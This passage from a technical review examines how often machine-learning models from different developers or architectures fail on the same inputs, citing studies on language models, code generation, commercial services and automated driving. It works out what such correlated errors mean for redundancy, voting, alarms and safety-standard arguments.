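Kaplan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials*, varied the data and the architecture separately. They built MatPES, a dataset that includes many arrangements from simulations of moving atoms, and trained three graph-based architectures on it. They also trained each architecture on Materials Project data. These are the average force errors on test examples, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström:

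| Architecture | Materials Project data | MatPES data |
|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 297 | 181 |
| CHGNet | 265 | 136 |
| TensorNet | 289 | 148 |

Changing the data reduced the error by 116 to 141 units, while changing the architecture made a difference of at most 45. The test examples come from MatPES, which favours models trained on it. But training on MatPES also largely corrected the softening on high-energy arrangements from a separate source. MatPES has only about 435,000 structures, compared with 1.58 million in the larger of the two Materials Project sets, so the kind of example evidently mattered more than the number.

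More data can also preserve a bias if a biased model helps choose the examples. In *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and Its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, researchers used a version of MACE-MP-0 to generate arrangements of a liquid for further training. That model made oxygen-hydrogen bonds too flexible, and models fine-tuned only on those arrangements simulated chemical reactions that do not happen.

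The problem has persisted since it was first found in earlier models. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) notes that atomic arrangements near equilibrium still dominate most training sets. *Symmetry-Based Parameter Efficient Low-Rank Fine-Tuning for High-Throughput Calculation of Lattice Thermal Conductivity* (2026) warns that MatterSim, which was trained on several million DFT calculations, may also model materials as too soft.

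A few new DFT calculations on high-energy arrangements are a better check for softening than another potential trained on the same data. But DFT also produced the training labels, so these calculations cannot reveal errors in DFT itself. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the version of DFT used for most of these datasets tends to underestimate the strength of weak bonds. A potential that reproduces this error will agree with the new calculations, so finding the error requires a more accurate calculation or a laboratory measurement.

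## Deployed models trained on overlapping data

The weather and materials models share datasets that anyone can inspect, but companies that sell AI models seldom publish their training data. A customer who buys a second company's model to check the first therefore cannot know how much data the two have in common. Researchers can still run both models on the same inputs and count the shared errors.

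### Commercial services that fail on the same inputs

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used a 2020–2022 audit of nine commercial services. Three identified emotions from faces, three recognised spoken commands and three classified reviews as positive or negative. The sellers included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu.

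On all eleven test datasets, the three services failed together more often than independence predicts. Multiplying the published error rates gives the expected figures, shown here for seven of the datasets:

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Best service's errors that another got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFNET (faces) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 36% |
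| FER+ (faces) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 58% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 41% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 47% |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.001% | 87% |
| SHOP (reviews) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.09% | 50% |
| WAIMAI (reviews) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 41% |

Multiplying error rates underestimates joint failures most where the services are most accurate. On FLUENT, the services failed together about 260 times as often as the product of their error rates. An alarm triggered by disagreement would still have been useful. On ten of the eleven datasets, at least one of the other two services was right on 33% to 68% of the best service's errors, and on AMNIST the share was about 87%. But reviews have only two possible labels, so when all three services misclassify one, they agree and the alarm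 doesn't sound.

Joint failures were also hard to remove. When a service improved from one year to the next, on average only 10% of its improvement came on inputs that both competitors got wrong, although these made up 27% of the inputs it could have corrected. Amazon's service, for example, reduced its error rate on WAIMAI by 2.5 percentage points. It stopped misjudging 78 reviews that both competitors had got wrong, but it began misjudging 78 others that they also got wrong, so the number of joint failures stayed the same.

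Hard inputs explain part of the overlap. Ten people had labelled each face in FER+, and the services failed together more often on faces that divided the labellers. But they also failed together on some faces that nearly everyone labelled the same way. On FLUENT, the weakest service got 8.1% of recordings wrong. If the other two services had made all their errors within that 8.1%, at random, all three would have failed together on about 0.6% of recordings. They actually did so on 1.0%. Either some of those recordings were much harder than others, or the services shared more specific weaknesses.

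People's errors overlap too. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results matched each other more closely than the models' did. The models' overlap also varied with skin tone, which an average over all patients would have hidden. On the darkest skin, they failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often.

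### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Comparing two models' answers reveals a shared error only if their wrong answers differ, and error correlation does not measure whether they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often wrong answers match on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Comparing two models' answers on Helm would therefore reveal about 40% of the questions that both got wrong.

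More accurate models matched more often. If both models in a pair are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression for Helm predicts a match rate of about 74% instead of 60%. Sharing a developer adds only two percentage points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy adds about five points, a shared developer seven and a shared base architecture eight.

According to Kim and colleagues, a study by Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure accounts for the probability each model gives to every answer.

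Better models could make the same errors without having learned the same misconceptions. As models improve, the questions they still miss may be those with one especially tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models appear to share errors.

A different company name does not guarantee a different model either. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

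### Seventeen models, fewer than three independent voters

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight developer families, and five were variants of one model, Qwen2.5-VL. On 20,001 questions, the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Bugaud calculates that the 17 models were equivalent to only 2.86 independent voters.

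The family variants are only a small part of the reason. If the correlation between every two of M models is r, Bugaud's measure of the effective number of voters simplifies to:

M / (1 + (M − 1)·r²)

Seventeen models from 17 different families, all correlated at 0.53, would therefore still be worth only 3.1 voters. That number also depends on the definition. If it means the number of independent models whose average would have the same random error, r replaces r² in the formula, and the 17 models are worth only 1.8. Adding more models at the same correlation could not raise that above 1/r, or 1.9.

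Some of this correlation comes from the scoring rather than the models. Ten people had answered each question, and a model's score depended on how many of them gave the same answer as the model. When the people disagreed, all the models tended to score lower.

A vote weighted by each model's accuracy scored 86.7%, barely more than the best model's 86.3%. Choosing the best of the 17 answers to each question would have scored 95.1%. Combining each model family's answers into one, then giving the better families more weight, raised the vote's score to 87.2%.

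Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that adding equally correlated models eventually stops helping. They give each model a hidden score on each question, part of which reflects a difficulty common to all models, and count an error when the score falls below a threshold. If each model's error rate is e and the correlation between hidden scores is r, even the best way of combining infinitely many models has an error rate of

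Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r = 0.5, models that are each wrong 20% of the time cannot get below 11.7% together, and models that are each wrong 1% of the time cannot get below 0.05%.

Correlations between pairs can also underestimate how often all the models in a large group fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 frontier models. On mathematics, programming and science questions without answer options, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations predicted. Almost every multiple-choice question was answered correctly by at least one model, even when all 67 had failed the same science question without the options.

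That does not make the models more diverse on multiple-choice tests. If 67 models guessed at random among four options, the probability that all would be wrong is (3/4)⁶⁷, or about four in a billion. At least one model is nearly always right, but a system cannot identify which one. Even so, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models of the time got wrong, and on some of them all 37 chose the same wrong option.

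### Forecasts and estimates

The way researchers define an error can also produce a very high correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models from different companies, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act as one oracle with some noise.

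But the error here is the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Suppose that half of the events happen, and that two forecasters pick their probabilities at random between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is

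(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

although they have nothing in common. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the three models think alike. Their shared direction of error is better evidence: all three overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 openly available models 529 questions with numerical answers that people can only estimate, and measured each error in powers of ten. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which makes their errors correlated. After removing this trend, they still found a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 between two models' average errors on a question. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families.

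Asking one model thirty times and averaging its answers reduced the error by only 1.7% in the median case. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced it by 6.6% compared with repeated answers from each of the five alone, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Removing every suspect question changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the errors.

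### Why a different developer barely reduced shared errors

Gorbett and colleagues directly tested whether a checker from a different developer family shares fewer errors with the model it checks. They gave 15 models from five families true and false claims, and used linear classifiers on the models' internal activations to determine whether each model treated a claim as true. They counted how often two models treated the same false claim as true.

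Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the rate of joint false acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The joint failure formula explains why. Its first term depends only on the two error rates, and changing the correlation does not affect it. Two of the five families also contained just one model each, and these two models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in cross-family pairs, which made those pairs look worse. Leaving them out allows a fairer comparison:

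| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0.364 | 0.295 |
| Shared errors expected by chance | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Shared errors added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Both accept a false claim | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Correlation accounts for about half of the shared errors, so reducing it by a fifth removes only about one percentage point. Even that gain disappeared when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size. Individual pairs, by contrast, ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

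Correlation matters more when failures are rare, because two models would then almost never fail together by chance. The same fall in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, would then remove more than a quarter of the joint failures. Results from models that accept a fifth of all false claims may understate how much a model from a different developer could help in a much more reliable system, provided that correlations fall by as much there.

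Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. On three datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. The check alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. It cannot detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

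### Predicting which models fail together

Some pairs share fewer wrong answers than others, and ordinary conversation offers a clue as to which. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor. For two replies x and y, the distance is

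(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed length and xy is the two replies joined together. Replies with patterns in common compress better together, so their distance is small. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the characters of each reply shuffled and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled text predicted. What remains reflects how the replies are put together, not their length or which characters they use.

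On ten unrelated benchmarks, models that were further apart on this compression measure shared fewer wrong answers, even after adjustment for accuracy and for how similar their replies were in meaning. The link was weak, with an average partial rank correlation of −0.216, or about 5% of the variation in ranks. The correlation was only about half as large when the adjustment used better measures of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors after adjustment for the compression measure.

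The practical gain was also modest. Under majority vote, sets of five models chosen to be far apart gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right ones per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for equally capable sets. Requiring four of the five to agree gave no advantage beyond answering fewer questions. A team with labelled test cases would do better to count shared errors directly, but a team without them can use this method to narrow down the candidates.

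### Programs written by different models

Language models also make the N-version programming experiments easy to repeat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in five programming languages. A vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and a vote among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Varying the language helped much less than varying the model, and varying the prompt hardly helped at all.

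Its measure of overlap, Z, equals ρ·√(T − 1), where ρ is the error correlation used here and T is the number of tests per problem. With ten ordinary tests per problem, the average Z of 2.04 implies a correlation of about 0.68 between two programs for the same problem. The correlation was roughly 0.77 for inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed. Across pairs of models, it ranged from about 0.27 for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash to about 0.80 for two weaker models.

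Stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found for multiple-choice answers. Both results can be right, because this one concerns which tests a program fails and theirs concerns which wrong option a model picks.

Voting among five programs from one model solved 94% of problems, compared with 91% for sets that mixed models, although the mixed sets gained more from voting. The single-model sets probably scored higher because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening, and so supplied more of those sets.

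*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original missile specification. It made 69 attempts using 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on a million random cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

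Nearly all of this overlap came from one mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains them. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 cases. These 18 included programs in all three languages, so using a different language did not prevent the mistake.

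Ron and colleagues report that voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 cases. The other programs failed on about 173 cases on average. Voting did little against the common mistake. A randomly chosen program had a 37.5% chance of failing on the 419 cases, and the chance that at least two programs in a random trio would do so was still 31%.

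### Different makers, mostly one kind of algorithm

Nearly all the language models in these studies are transformers, so the studies test the effect of changing the developer much more than that of changing the algorithm. Even the base architectures that Kim and colleagues compared are mostly transformer variants. The commercial services that Toups and colleagues studied may have used more varied algorithms, but the companies disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

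Models from different makers can also share training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists things two AI systems can have in common, including training data, an ancestor model, training methods and tools. Switching vendors changes the training methods and possibly the ancestor model, but the vendors have usually trained on much of the same public text.

Shared text, similar training methods and hard questions would each make errors overlap, and none of these studies varied one while holding the others fixed. The gap between 0.67 within developer families and 0.53 across them can't be attributed to any one of these causes, because models from one family usually share data, design and training methods. The 0.53 across families could come largely from ambiguous questions or from common training data.

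The comparisons of transformers with Mamba and recurrent networks did hold the training text fixed, but they used small models and tasks that reveal little about shared errors. A correlation measured between two deployed models still holds for that pair on those inputs, whatever caused it. But a designer cannot infer from it whether replacing one of the models with one that uses a different kind of algorithm would lower the correlation.

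## What measured correlation allows a safety argument to claim

A safety argument sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a team trains two models on the same data with different algorithms and counts how often both fail. How far that count supports the argument depends on what the second model is for. The most ambitious plan is to use it to reduce the amount of test data needed, and correlation between the models' failures undermines this plan the most.

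### The test data that independence would save

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated the possible saving for automated driving. Germany had about four road deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million kilometres. They assume that people would expect an automated car to be at least ten times safer, and they allot at most half of the remaining risk to perception, since other faults can also kill. At the most lenient limits of both assumptions, perception may cause one fatal failure in 5 billion kilometres, a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre.

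To show directly that a car meets this target, a team could drive N kilometres without a fatal failure. If the true failure probability were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ᴺ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, which gives:

N ≥ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/(2 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 15 billion kilometres

With one labelled frame every ten metres, the test needs 1.5 trillion frames. Even at the lowest estimate of €0.78 per frame, labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

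Suppose the car has two subsystems that fail independently, each able to detect other road users on its own. The pair meets the target if each subsystem fails at most once in about 71,000 kilometres, because squaring that per-kilometre probability gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each subsystem then needs about 261,000 kilometres of testing without a failure. Testing both would take 52 million frames, which would cost about €40 million to label.

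With correlated errors, the joint failure rate is about p² + ρp. At ρ = 0.01 the second term dominates, so each subsystem may fail only 100 times as often as the whole system is allowed to. More generally, the gain cannot exceed 1/ρ. The same formulas also give the result for a correlation of 0.5:

| Test | Each subsystem may fail once in | Frames to label | Lowest labelling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
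| Whole system, directly | – | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two subsystems, ρ = 0 | 71,000 km | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two subsystems, ρ = 0.01 | 50 million km | 37 billion | €29 billion |
| Two subsystems, ρ = 0.5 | 2.5 billion km | 1.8 trillion | €1.4 trillion |

Once the correlation exceeds about 0.4, testing two subsystems separately takes more data than testing the whole system once. Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.7 for networks trained on the same images, and most pairs of different algorithms in the earlier experiments had correlations between 0.4 and 0.7.

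However, those models failed on 1% to 30% of inputs, and a correlation measured at such error rates may not hold for failures that are millions of times rarer. Knight and Leveson's programs, which failed on 0.07% of cases on average, had a correlation of only about 0.018. Even that correlation would make joint failures at most about 55 times rarer than failures of a single program.

A third subsystem helps less when failures are correlated. If all three subsystems failed independently, 1.5 million frames would be enough for the test. If the first two subsystems' failures have a correlation of 0.01, and their joint failures have the same correlation with the third's failures, the test takes 5 billion frames.

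The calculation for independent subsystems also depends on the unit. Gottschalk and colleagues count failures per kilometre, so two failures at different points in the same kilometre count as one joint failure. Counting per frame would reduce the 52 million frames to about 5 million, but the direct test would still need 1.5 trillion frames. A safety argument that multiplies probabilities therefore has to justify its unit as well as the independence of the errors.

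### Proving that the correlation is low

Proving that ρ is only 0.01, so that a team can use the shorter test, takes as much driving as the direct test. The team would have to show that the second subsystem is right on about 99% of the first one's failures. For 95% confidence, it needs about 300 failures of the first subsystem with no joint failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A subsystem that fails once in 50 million kilometres takes 15 billion kilometres to fail 300 times.

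Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the larger reduction in testing that full independence would allow. They use a standard formula for the uncertainty of a correlation and find that proving independence takes about z²/p observations, where p is the tolerable failure rate of the whole system and z depends on the confidence required. With their value for 95% confidence (z² ≈ 2.7), that is 13.5 billion kilometres. Proving independence can't take much less driving than the direct test because both require finding joint failures, which hardly ever occur.

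Simulation could produce failures faster, but the result would be valid only if simulated failures overlapped as much as real ones. Gottschalk and colleagues also suggest having a strong network, rather than people, label the test images. That reduces the cost, but the labelling network may make the same mistakes as the models under test.

The five networks that saw the same handwritten digits from different angles had an average correlation of only 0.24, yet all five were wrong together on about 3% of digits. Multiplying their error rates, which assumes independence, would have predicted 0.09%. Some still believe that different models fail independently. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, for example, says ensembles of networks combine "models that make independent errors".

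A team can make a weaker claim about joint failures without assuming anything about independence. Suppose it runs both models on 100,000 representative, correctly labelled inputs, each model fails 100 times, and they never fail together. The team can then claim with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. Multiplying the two models' failure rates would give one in a million, which is about 30 times lower than the bound the test supports.

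### Votes that do worse than their best member

A vote among models can be useful even if their errors aren't independent, but different architectures alone don't make it useful. Rosales and colleagues formed 364 trios from different image models, and most did worse under majority vote than their best member. Machida's vote on digits also did worse than its best member. Rosales's trios did better when the researchers averaged the models' output scores and chose the answer with the highest average.

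Averaging the models' probabilities has an advantage over voting because it takes each model's confidence into account. Suppose one model gives "truck" a probability of 90%, while two others give "van" 55% and "truck" 45%. The vote is two to one for "van", but the average probability of "truck" is 60%. Averaging helps if the confident model is usually right. It can't help when all three are confident of the same wrong answer. It also hides disagreement unless the system records it separately.

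Choosing models because they disagree doesn't solve the problem. Trios whose members disagreed more tended to gain less, probably because much of the disagreement came from weak members. On damaged photographs, the average accuracy of a trio's members predicted its gain better than their disagreement did.

In a second test, Rosales and colleagues took 11 networks of different widths and depths from one large network, and all 11 shared its weights. Averaging improved accuracy by less than 0.04% in all 165 trios. The networks had nominally different architectures but a common origin, so a safety argument should describe how the models were trained as well as how they are built.

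For a vote or an average, the relevant claim is the measured error rate of the whole combination, compared with that of its best member. A high correlation doesn't invalidate this claim, but it often means the extra models bring no improvement.

### Alarms need somewhere safe to go

A moderate correlation can be acceptable for an alarm, but the system has to be able to handle the alarms. If two models each fail on one input in a thousand and ρ = 0.5, exactly one of them is wrong on about one input in a thousand. At ten decisions per second, there would be an alarm every 100 seconds on average, and half of the alarms would be needless because only the checker is wrong. Errors tend to come in runs, so there would be fewer but longer alarms.

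*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes an experimental golf cart that the British-Japanese project TIGARS fitted with cameras and LIDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. During laboratory tests, the cart sometimes registered an object at a safe distance as too close. A single false brake signal brought it to a complete stop before it could accelerate again. The proposed remedy was to brake only after several signals in a row, but that would also delay the response to a real obstacle.

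Designers must also choose what counts as disagreement, because two object detectors almost never draw exactly the same box around a pedestrian. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2024) treats two detections as the same only if their labels match and the boxes' shared area is more than 80% of their combined area. A looser rule would cause fewer needless alarms but accept larger errors.

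A disagreement also doesn't show which model is right. With two models, the designer has to trust one more than the other, add a third, or provide a response that is safe whichever model is wrong. A car may be able to slow down and pull over, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. The evidence for an alarm therefore has to include both the pair's error exposure and a test of what the system does when the alarm sounds.

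### What replicas and reloading protect against

Some failures begin after training. Radiation can flip a bit in a model's memory, and an attacker can use a software flaw to alter its weights. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) combined several models with "rejuvenation", which here means regularly reloading a model from a safe copy.

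They trained three networks of different architectures on the same German traffic signs. The networks were between 92% and 96% accurate. On average, the errors that two of them shared amounted to 44% of the errors made by the less accurate of the two. That corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.4 if the models have equal error rates. The researchers then damaged the weights at random, which lowered accuracy to between 75% and 77%, and calculated how reliable different systems would be over time:

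| System | Reloading only after a crash | Also reloading every 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two models that may skip a decision | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three models with a vote | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Two models did better than three because the study counts a skipped decision as reliable. With the published error rate and overlap, two undamaged models would disagree on at least 7% of signs, so the advantage depends on whether the car can safely go without an answer that often. A single model with regular reloading also did better than three without it, so much of the benefit comes from the reloading.

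These percentages may be wrong. The paper rates three damaged models as more reliable (92.7%) than two undamaged ones voting with one damaged one (88.2%), which is implausible, and its formula for three models in the same condition appears to have a misplaced bracket. The formula for dependent errors that the paper quotes earlier gives three undamaged models 94.1%, less than the best network's 96.0%.

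In a driving simulation, the researchers used three object detectors of different sizes from the YOLOv5 family. They damaged a model every 8 seconds on average. Without regular reloading, the car crashed in 33 of 40 runs, and with reloading every 3 seconds it crashed in none. On one of the eight routes, they also tried longer intervals, and the car crashed in one of five runs with reloading every 5 seconds and in three of five with reloading every 9 seconds.

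This is good evidence that reloading protects against damage to a model's memory. It is only weak evidence about different algorithms, because the experiment did not test a single regularly reloaded model or three identical copies. Identical copies on separate hardware can outvote a flipped bit just as well. Reloading restores every mistake that a model learned from its training data, and the undamaged models still share those mistakes. When the models disagreed in the simulation, the car kept its current speed and steering, which would be dangerous if an unseen obstacle lay ahead.

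### Why a second algorithm can still be worth adding

Adding a second algorithm takes fewer resources than most other sources of diversity, because it needs no new sensors or labels, only development and computing time. It can protect against a programming error in the first model's training or prediction code, as long as the second model uses different code. It won't help if a shared program crops or rescales every image wrongly before the images reach either model.

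A different algorithm can also avoid a weakness specific to the first, such as a forest's inability to follow a trend beyond its training data. On ImageNet, a vision transformer exposed 27% of the base model's errors, compared with 17% for a retrained copy. If every disagreement led to a safe response, adding the transformer would cut the base model's undetected errors by a factor of about 1.4. This improvement is real but far smaller than the ten- to hundredfold gains that Bloomfield and colleagues report for separately written programs.

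Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using diversity deliberately, but they warn against assuming independence and want designers to use measured failure correlations where possible. They suggest measures such as using different model architectures, training sets and development tools, putting sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels, and keeping the development team separate from the testing team. Designers should weigh the benefits of diversity against the added complexity and the additional openings for attackers.

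Another suggestion is to divide the task among specialists. The project tested this on a small model car. One network classified the track as straight or curved, and a second network trained for that case predicted the steering. Steering predictions improved significantly, but the first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist. Such a system can improve accuracy without adding redundancy, because only one specialist handles each input and an error by the first network can make the steering prediction wrong.

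### Retraining can create new shared failures

A measured correlation applies to two particular trained models, and retraining either one can change it. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to distinguish attacks from normal computer traffic, then retrained it on twice as much data. Accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%. But 784 of the retrained network's roughly 1,700 errors were on sessions it had classified correctly before retraining.

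They call these "regression faults", after the software term for a fix that breaks something else. In a redundant system, such a fault may remove the protection the second model provided. For example, a camera network might recognise a kind of obstacle that the LIDAR channel misses. If retraining makes the network miss it too, the car has a new joint failure, even though the network is more accurate on average.

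Bloomfield and colleagues found regression faults in ensembles of networks, though they did not test for them with a camera and LIDAR. Amazon's review classifier also replaced old shared errors with new ones as it improved.

A team should therefore keep the old models' correct answers and check the new pair on the same inputs, especially those where one old model caught the other's error. The team still needs a fresh test set to estimate the new joint failure rate, because repeatedly correcting failures on one test set gradually adapts the models to it.

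### What safety standards accept

Safety engineers already treat diversity as good practice. Rosales and colleagues report that standards recommend it for preventing dependent failures in vehicles, for addressing the limits of machine-learning components, and for aviation software. They also warn that designers often mistake independent development for diverse design. *Taming Silent Failures*, a 2025 paper on checking AI systems while they run, describes ISO 26262 as the benchmark for functional safety in cars.

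According to ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), established functional-safety standards generally do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The report's architectural measures include redundancy, ensembles, diversity and functions that keep a system within safe limits. Changing the learning algorithm does not remove a cause of model error described in the report's introduction, which is training data that miss important cases.

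TR 5469 offers guidance, not mandatory requirements (Nemko, *ISO/IEC TR 5469*). Its planned successor, TS 22440, is still in development. The comment period for a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers architectural measures, quantitative targets and the safety analysis of datasets. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that someone has already divided the whole vehicle's tolerable risk into targets for each AI component. According to the paper, no such division exists for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Correlation matters most in making this division. In the calculation above, the same vehicle target allows each subsystem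 one failure in 71,000 kilometres if their errors are independent, but only one in 50 million if ρ = 0.01.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules from its concept paper on machine learning. Its first proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

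The public descriptions of these ISO, ISO/IEC and EASA documents contain no rule under which two algorithms trained on the same data count as sufficient redundancy. A team that relies on such a pair should expect to need its own evidence, including joint failure counts and an analysis of faults in the shared data.

### Comparing the alternatives

Each source of diversity removes different causes of shared failure, and the cost varies widely:

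| Second component | Main added cost | What it can help with | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithm, same data | Development and computing | Weaknesses of one method, some software bugs | Modest gain over retraining on ImageNet |
| Same kind of model, separate data from one source | Labelling | Chance gaps in one sample | Lower correlation, but no fewer joint failures when data were split |
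| Model trained on another collection | Collecting and labelling | Gaps and labelling habits of one collection | Least overlap on ImageNet, but objectives also differed |
| Different sensor | Hardware, new data, maintenance | Information missing from one sensor | Low correlations in small experiments |
| Physical or rule-based check | Expert work and verification | Errors that break a known rule | Strong where a suitable rule exists, but narrow |

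Separate data can be expensive. Gottschalk and colleagues' estimates imply that labelling 100,000 driving frames would cost between about €78,000 and €2.25 million. A team that can afford this also has to decide whether to train a second model on the frames or improve both models with the combined data.

A new sensor can supply information that no algorithm could recover from the original image. But the design has to keep the sensor's channel separate. Gottschalk and colleagues note that if one network merges all the sensor data, the team can only test the whole system directly, because it has no redundant subsystems to test separately. Different sensors can also share a blind spot. In the golf-cart tests, the LIDAR was supposed to cover the area the camera could not see, but it sometimes missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly.

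Rules that are not learned from the training data can catch some errors. On the golf cart, for example, a detected object should have a plausible distance, and the distance function should return no value if there is no object. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor, built from formal specifications, that puts a system into a safe state when it detects a violation. Engineers can trace each alarm to a stated safety goal, which is much harder with a second neural network.

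But a rule covers only what someone thought to write down. If both the detector and the distance function miss a pedestrian, their outputs agree and the check passes. A physics-based model covers more situations, though, as in weather forecasting, it may share data or starting conditions with the model it checks.

The joint failures are the best guide to which alternative to choose. If they are mostly images in which the important detail is hidden, another sensor is more promising than another algorithm. If they come from one region or kind of weather that the training data lack, new examples are likely to help. If the labels are wrong, the team should correct them before comparing more models. Another algorithm makes most sense when the inputs contain the necessary information, the examples and labels are sound, and the existing models still fail for reasons that a different method might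 avoid.
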